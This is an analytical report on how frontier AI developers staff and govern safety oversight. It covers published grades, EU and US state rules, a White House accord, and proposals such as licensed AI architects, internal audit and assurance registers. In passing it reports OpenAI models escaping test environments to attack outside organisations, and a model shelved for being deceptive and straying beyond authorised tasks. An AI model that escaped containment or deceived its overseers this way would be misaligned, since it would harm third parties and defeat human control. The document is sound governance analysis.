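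The companies have since published fuller frameworks, partly because legal deadlines were approaching. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and asked seven outside experts to grade it. The American companies' grades were:

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | C+ |
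| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F |

The three Chinese companies and France's Mistral got D- or F in each of the first two columns. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

The governance grade is a limited measure of staffing, because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing and the other covers the company's structure and mission. Anthropic's B therefore partly reflects its policies for employees who report wrongdoing. The reviewers also chose their own weights, so comparing these grades with SaferAI's percentages would not measure progress. The written findings are more useful. In mid-2026 the leading frameworks still sometimes lacked independent audits and clear decision-makers, so longer documents had not fixed the main problems that Stelling and colleagues found. Four companies, including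 all three leaders, had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

### What the law requires of staffing

The EU has the most detailed rules on who should oversee frontier AI inside a company. Its AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. These companies can show they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

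The code divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts, much like the three lines model with the board added:

- Oversight, for example by a board committee.
- Ownership, by the executives who run the activities that create the risk.
- Support and monitoring, by at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance that the system works, for example from the head of internal audit or an outside assessor.

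Under the code, a company that follows this pattern counts as having allocated responsibility properly. The executive who supports and monitors risk work must not also run activities that could create the risk, such as research or product development. The code also requires companies to give overseers enough staff, money, information and computing power.

OpenAI's decision to put one vice-president in charge of both research and safety does not fit this pattern unless another executive does the monitoring. The same would be true of Anthropic if its Responsible Scaling Officer also led its research. Neither arrangement necessarily breaches the code, because the pattern is only one way to satisfy it, and the full documents that companies send to the EU's AI Office may name someone else to do the monitoring. But the AI Office, which gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, has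 good reason to ask who does it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves staffing almost entirely to the companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it, but they do not have to create any particular post. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Violations of a vague framework are harder to prove, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises modest.

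The Californian law helps overseers most by protecting whistleblowers. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, roughly the people who do this work. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with directors and officers at least every quarter. These rules give safety staff some of a protected officer's security, but do not guarantee them a post, a budget or a place at the launch meeting. An employee who thinks only that a model needs more testing may not be able to show such a danger.

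New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three states reserves oversight work for a licensed profession.

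### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, for which SpaceX now appears in the White House's statements. The accord calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models, as set out by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

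1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for their technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by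 then to review their compliance.

Much of this resembles the EU code's division of responsibility, but the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, a White House adviser, presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

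The published terms leave out most of what determines whether an overseer can do the job. They set no qualifications for the internal team or the auditor, so a company could meet the deadline by moving experienced evaluators into the team or by giving a new title to staff who report to the head of product. The terms also do not protect team members who object.

The outside auditor is supposed to be independent, but the company hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The terms don't specify how long the appointment lasts, whether the auditor may also sell the company other services, or whether anyone outside will see the findings. They also set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company can therefore keep its promise on 31 December by signing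 a contract.

The accord gives neither the team nor the auditor the power to stop a release. It requires the board committee to make sure that problems are fixed, but it doesn't require the company to delay a release until then. In the hypothetical launch case, the team could report the hole in the filter, the auditor could confirm it and the committee could ask for a patch, all after the model had gone on sale.

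The accord will probably change companies with weaker oversight the most. OpenAI already has a board committee with stronger powers than the accord requires, and Anthropic has committed to third-party audits in its framework. At xAI, a competent team and a real audit would be a large improvement. The incentive to provide them comes mainly from publicity and from the possibility, raised in the accord, that its measures might become law.

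### Warnings without authority

Technology companies employed people to raise concerns about AI for years before these frameworks existed. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethical principles into product development. The researchers found that company policies often had little connection with what product teams did. Ethics staff struggled to get attention when colleagues were focused on a launch, and their results were hard to express in the metrics companies used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on to persuade people. Workers therefore took a personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

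That research is now dated. It was a small interview study of people with reason to be frustrated, and it mostly concerned issues such as fairness rather than catastrophic risk. Today's safety teams have written thresholds, technical tests and, in some places, legal protection. Even so, reports from OpenAI in 2026 describe very similar problems.

Two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a *New York Times* investigation carried in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging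 Face, which hosts AI models and data, and several other organisations.

The *New York Times* saw the emails, so this is stronger evidence than former employees' memories, though it does not prove that better monitoring would have stopped the attacks. Employees also said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, according to a summary of the investigation by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). If that is right, an executive with a large stake in releasing models on time was also deciding how much caution the tests needed. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports OpenAI's spokesman's response that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has special channels for reporting them. But the two employees had already reached top executives, and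 they still lacked somebody with the power to delay the tests who did not also have to meet the release date.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, helped draft the company's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (*离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足*, 2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants several layers of protection, as in aviation or nuclear power, so that an ordinary mistake cannot become a disaster.

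Robinson described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), but he complained that the company kept moving to the next launch. One former employee's account can't settle whether he is right about the culture, but it suggests that a company can produce a detailed safety report for every launch without satisfying the person in charge of the reports.

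### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

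This is the best public example of internal oversight stopping a release at a frontier developer. The model was nearly ready, the delay was presumably expensive, and OpenAI cited its own tests as the reason. The decision would also count in its favour under the US Justice Department's test of whether compliance staff have ever stopped a deal.

The decision to hold back the model is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a release by themselves. Public accounts do not show whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision, whether the board committee demanded it, or whether executives would have accepted the same advice in the spring. By September the company was under intense scrutiny over the attacks on Hugging Face and others. Releasing a model with known deception problems could have seriously damaged the company, so executives had more to lose from a bad launch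 than from a delay. They had apparently weighed those risks differently when the two employees sent their warning.

Axios reported in November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe.

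Anthropic's point exposes a gap in oversight that focuses on launches. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, before any release. OpenAI's governance framework covers publicly released models, but it covers those used inside the company only "in some cases", where a model might get around human control. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before many of its employees start using a model. An overseer who could veto only releases would have had no say in the tests that the two employees wanted to monitor more closely.

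## Proposals for new AI oversight roles and professions

Researchers, practitioners and governments have proposed five main ways to staff AI oversight better: a licensed profession whose members sign off AI systems, a legally protected AI officer, internal audit, outside reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework, and a register of people qualified to check AI systems. Only the plans for internal audit and outside reviews deal specifically with frontier developers. The others mostly concern companies that build or use more ordinary AI products, so they need adapting to fit Anthropic or OpenAI.

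### A licensed AI Architect

NiFhaolain and colleagues want the law to require a member of a new profession, the "AI Architect", to sign off certain AI systems. Other programmers would not need a licence. The architect would check the training data, oversee significant changes and approve the system's use, so the job would start well before launch. At OpenAI, the job might have covered the tests during which models attacked Hugging Face. Only the architect could sign off explanations of how a model reaches its decisions, because a company may prefer an explanation that protects its trade secrets or hides that it refused someone a loan unfairly.

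The architect's duties to the profession would come before those to the employer. An architect who did the job badly could face disciplinary proceedings, which might end with a court striking them off the register. People harmed by the system could also sue the architect for negligence, and compulsory insurance would cover the damages. In either case the architect would have to justify the decision to other experts in the field.

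To support the comparison with older professions, NiFhaolain and colleagues searched a European Commission database and found 229 regulated professions in Ireland, 69 of which must carry professional indemnity insurance. They sorted the 69 by whether bad work threatens people's health, safety or rights, and pointed out that AI developers can affect all three but are not regulated in this way. "Rights" includes property rights, so the list has estate agents, letting agents and tax advisers alongside surgeons. The survey does not show whether regulating these occupations reduced harm. NiFhaolain and colleagues suggest testing that for AI by comparing systems built with and without an architect. The comparison would not be informative if careful companies were the first to hire architects.

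Insurance would be hard to extend to catastrophic risk. Insurers can price surgeons' mistakes because they have records of many operations, some of which go wrong every year. They have no comparable record of models helping someone make a pathogen, and the damage could far exceed any policy's limit. An insurer might still ask useful questions about an architect's tests before agreeing to insure the architect.

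The proposal's main advantage is that a company could not eliminate the job by reorganising. NiFhaolain and colleagues contrast the architect with today's "ethical leads", whose advice a company can ignore and whose posts it can abolish. OpenAI could reorganise its safety teams but would still need an architect's signature. Governments would start by requiring an architect for the AI systems they buy, which would create demand before the law covered other buyers.

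Sharma (2025) would go further and license the engineers who build AI. The plan, as described in Lawfare, includes degrees from accredited universities, compulsory licences, independent organisations that write codes of conduct and technical guidelines, and penalties for breaking them. Courts would hold engineers to a malpractice standard based on what competent members of the profession customarily do. This would cover the early choices about data and testing that cause many failures. But regulators would have to decide who counts as an AI engineer, a harder version of the problem Canada has had with software engineers. The narrower licence for people who sign off systems looks more practical.

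### A protected AI officer

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in Ireland and Britain whose organisations used AI in their main business. Some wanted companies to have an AI equivalent of the data protection officer and asked why the EU's AI Act had not created one. The researchers attribute the call for compulsory oversight roles to only two interviewees, one in marketing operations and one in business development, so this is thin evidence of demand. More of them shared the underlying complaint. Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and some described departments that each thought another should handle AI compliance.

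The interviewees did not work out what powers the officer would have. An officer modelled directly on the data protection officer would have access to top management and protection from punishment, but no power to stop a launch. This would have given OpenAI's safety staff more security, but done less for the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring.

Huijts and Suilen (2025), in *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*, recommend an AI officer with much more authority. After a six-month trial of a shared AI platform for 300 users at Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, they concluded that existing staff could not take on the work of choosing models, overseeing legal and ethical risks and controlling budgets. The officer, who could be one person or a team, would set and enforce the rules.

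The officer at Fontys does a manager's job. If the X-FAB ruling on data protection officers' conflicts of interest applied to AI, that officer could not be the independent officer McCormack's interviewees had in mind. A frontier developer might need both roles, but it should not give them to the same person.

### Internal audit

Gomez and colleagues propose that internal auditors examine the model itself, the systems around it, such as access controls and incident response, and the way people make decisions about it. Auditors who look at only one of these can miss serious problems. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, but it failed to fix a known software weakness, which attackers exploited in 2017. An auditor who checked only the procedures could have found them sound. Checking the systems can show whether a developer would notice people getting past a model's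 safeguards, but not how often they would succeed.

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Internal auditors can inspect secret material without it leaving the company, but few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and outsiders may not trust the findings. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may also want to sell the developer consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in specialists when needed.

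Secrecy makes that mixture harder to achieve. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them, which protected Anthropic's secrets but meant METR had to take more on trust. OpenAI took a greater risk by giving another evaluator, Apollo Research, limited access to the normally hidden reasoning of two models, so that Apollo could check for deceptive behaviour itself.

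Auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models came out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover three or more releases. Auditing everything each quarter would take safety staff away from their work to answer auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest auditing governance yearly, auditing fast-changing risks more often, and automating the monitoring of systems such as access logs.

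Companies can also order a rapid review when something unexpected happens, but it takes six to eight weeks. In the hypothetical launch case, where the developer plans to release its model in two weeks, the report would arrive at least four weeks after the launch. Gomez and colleagues also have no results from a frontier developer showing that their design would reduce risk.

### Outside reviews of safety frameworks

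The White House accord specifies little about what its outside auditors must do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how widely such reviews could vary. In the least demanding version, a large accounting firm reads documents about the company's governance. The company announces that a review took place and delays nothing if the reviewer finds a problem. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical experts also interview staff and examine models and computer systems every year. The company publishes a summary and holds back some development or releases until it complies in the most important areas.

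None of the likely reviewers has all the skills for the job. Homewood and colleagues rated them as follows:

| Type of reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
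| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and at least one of Homewood's co-authors is affiliated with METR. Still, the ratings are a reasonable basis for pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm, as Homewood and colleagues suggest. The pairing would cost more, and each firm could blame the other for a missed problem.

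Such a review checks whether the company keeps its promises, not whether they are strong enough. A developer that drops a promise to pause can therefore pass the next review more easily. Vague promises also make a review easier to pass. Anthropic's framework said in 2025 that the company "may also solicit" outside experts' views before final decisions, a commitment it could hardly break. Homewood and colleagues want companies to state the conditions under which they will act, and reviewers to list any promise too vague to check.

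Reviews also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Developers can reduce these risks by limiting what each reviewer sees and recording which files they open, but limiting access also reduces how much a reviewer can vouch for.

### A register of AI assurance workers

AI assurance means checking whether AI systems are safe and do what they should. Britain had more than 524 AI assurance companies in 2024, employing about 12,500 people, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Customers cannot easily tell which of them are good. Some certificates exist, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* quotes a practitioner who says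 "There's no university course for this".

The government considered certifying or registering individual workers, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought standards for methods and firms were too immature. This also counts against certifying individuals, because examiners need to know which methods a competent worker should use. The government partly accepted this, saying that setting up a regulated industry body immediately "may be premature". It decided to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and an agreed list of skills, then work towards a certificate or register, perhaps for AI auditors first.

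A consortium led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, took on the work of developing an AI assurance profession in June 2026. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium's first-year tasks include a professional code, a list of skills, a registration process and guidance on the information that assurance workers need from the companies they check. BCS had already called for a register of these workers, and as a membership body it could gain from one. The result should be less one-sided because the consortium also includes UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation.

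By September 2026 the work was under way, but Britain still had no agreed list of skills or professional body for AI assurance, as the technology trade association techUK acknowledged in *One year on* (2026). UKAS is separately developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers a company's management system, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model.

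The register would be voluntary, so its influence would depend on whether customers insisted on registration. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* reports that investors are asking for evidence of assurance and that insurers are considering it when they decide what to cover. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) makes seven policy recommendations for professionalising the field. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the institute thinks market pressure can replace regulation only if organisations agree on shared definitions and practices. Registration, like any voluntary certificate, would not let an evaluator delay a launch.

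### How well the proposals fit frontier AI

Unlike accounting and medicine, frontier AI oversight is not a settled field with many employers, and this weakens each proposal in a different way.

#### No settled standard

An auditor can check a company's accounts against accounting rules, but Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) noted in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that AI had no universal standard for acceptable risk, so each developer set its own. Two years later, techUK complained that customers still could not easily verify or compare assurance firms' claims because there were no common benchmarks.

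This problem is most serious for the AI Architect proposal, because it relies on punishing bad work. Before a court can strike an architect off, somebody has to establish what a competent one would have done. If experts disagree about how much testing is enough, either almost any decision is defensible or the profession punishes whoever happened to sign off before a disaster. Sharma's malpractice standard has the same weakness, since a new profession has few customs for a court to apply.

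NiFhaolain and colleagues reply that a profession can adapt faster than legislation. The history of auditing partly supports this claim, but it took decades to settle what counted as a competent audit.

A stronger, more modest defence is that a profession can insist on honest procedure before it agrees on how much risk is acceptable. It can require members to report every failed test and forbid them to sign for evidence they have not examined. The PRA fined TSB's technology chief without needing a general theory of safe banking software. In the hypothetical launch case, the company's own framework requires the model to pass the test, so an architect who signed without a pass would have no excuse.

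#### Expertise that dates within months

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals were using its model in cyberattacks that people still directed closely. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Gomez and colleagues use this example to show how quickly audit plans can become outdated, and an examination syllabus would have the same problem. Rapid change therefore hurts certification most, because a certificate shows what somebody knew on the day of the test, and an evaluator's knowledge of ways around a model's safeguards may be obsolete within months.

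The people with the newest knowledge mostly work in the research teams whose models need checking. A developer could move some of them into internal audit, but they should not audit controls they recently helped design. Making them wait a year before auditing those controls would protect their independence, but three or more major models might come out in that time.

Defenders of certification can argue that some skills last. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the British government found that people who audit governance rely more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. A certificate could work reasonably well for governance auditors, but an employer would learn more about a tester from their recent work.

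#### Few employers and few clients

A licence is supposed to let a professional refuse an order and find work elsewhere. But the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers only nine developers, and an evaluator who leaves one after a public dispute may not be hired by the others. Supporters of the AI Architect can reply that hospitals, banks and governments would need architects too. Architects could make a living there, but probably with lower pay and less access to the most advanced models.

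This problem is worse for outside reviewers, because a specialist evaluation firm may depend on a few developers for most of its income. Homewood and colleagues reply that reviewers also have reputations to protect and that a developer can choose a reviewer that sells it no other services.

Concern for its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from failing as Enron's auditor, so a better remedy would be to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the reviewer, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified firms, but a regulator could still appoint the reviewer.

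#### Shares in the company

Frontier developers often pay staff partly in shares. One of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees said that a shareholder could not choose impartially between profit and ethics. Others said that bonuses often depended on goals such as getting a system certified, which rewarded staff for doing the minimum or even lying. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees were more willing to be dishonest as a group when they shared the reward. They suggest that a launch or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect.

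Share ownership is the most serious problem for the idea of an oversight officer who is protected from dismissal. The protection removes the fear of punishment but leaves a financial reason to stay quiet. Suppose an officer owns shares worth $3 million and expects a delayed launch to cut the company's value by 2%. The officer would then expect an objection that delayed the launch to cost them $60,000, even if no manager retaliated.

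Owning shares can also encourage caution, because a disaster might make them worthless. But an officer cannot lose more than the shares are worth, while the harm to others could be far greater. The simplest answer is to pay overseers in cash and forbid them to own shares in the company. That would make the job expensive to fill, and it would be awkward for researchers who move into oversight with shares they cannot yet sell. It is easier to ensure that an outside reviewer owns no shares, although the fee could still tempt the reviewer to favour the company.

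#### AI systems that test AI systems

Developers increasingly use AI to write safety tests, run them and grade the results. An architect might then sign off a model based on thousands of results that no person has read. McCormack and colleagues cite research showing that people often trust automated systems even when other evidence contradicts them. This again weakens the case for the AI Architect most, because that role depends on one person's ability to explain and defend a judgement.

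A developer may use a new model to test another one built from similar data, and both could miss the same faults. Supporters could point out that structural engineers sign for buildings they designed with software, but that software does much the same thing every time, and other engineers have used it on many buildings.

Internal auditors have more to gain, since automation lets them monitor a company's systems continuously without repeatedly asking staff for records. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the danger of an "infinite regress", in which each automated checker needs another to check it. People can prevent this by repeating some of the tests themselves. If an AI grader wrongly passed 50 of 1,000 tests, a person who repeated 100 at random would expect to find about five of the mistakes. If it wrongly passed only two, the same sample would miss both about four times in five. Random checks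 can therefore expose a grader that makes many mistakes, but to catch the few failures that could be catastrophic, people have to repeat every test where a wrong pass would be most dangerous.
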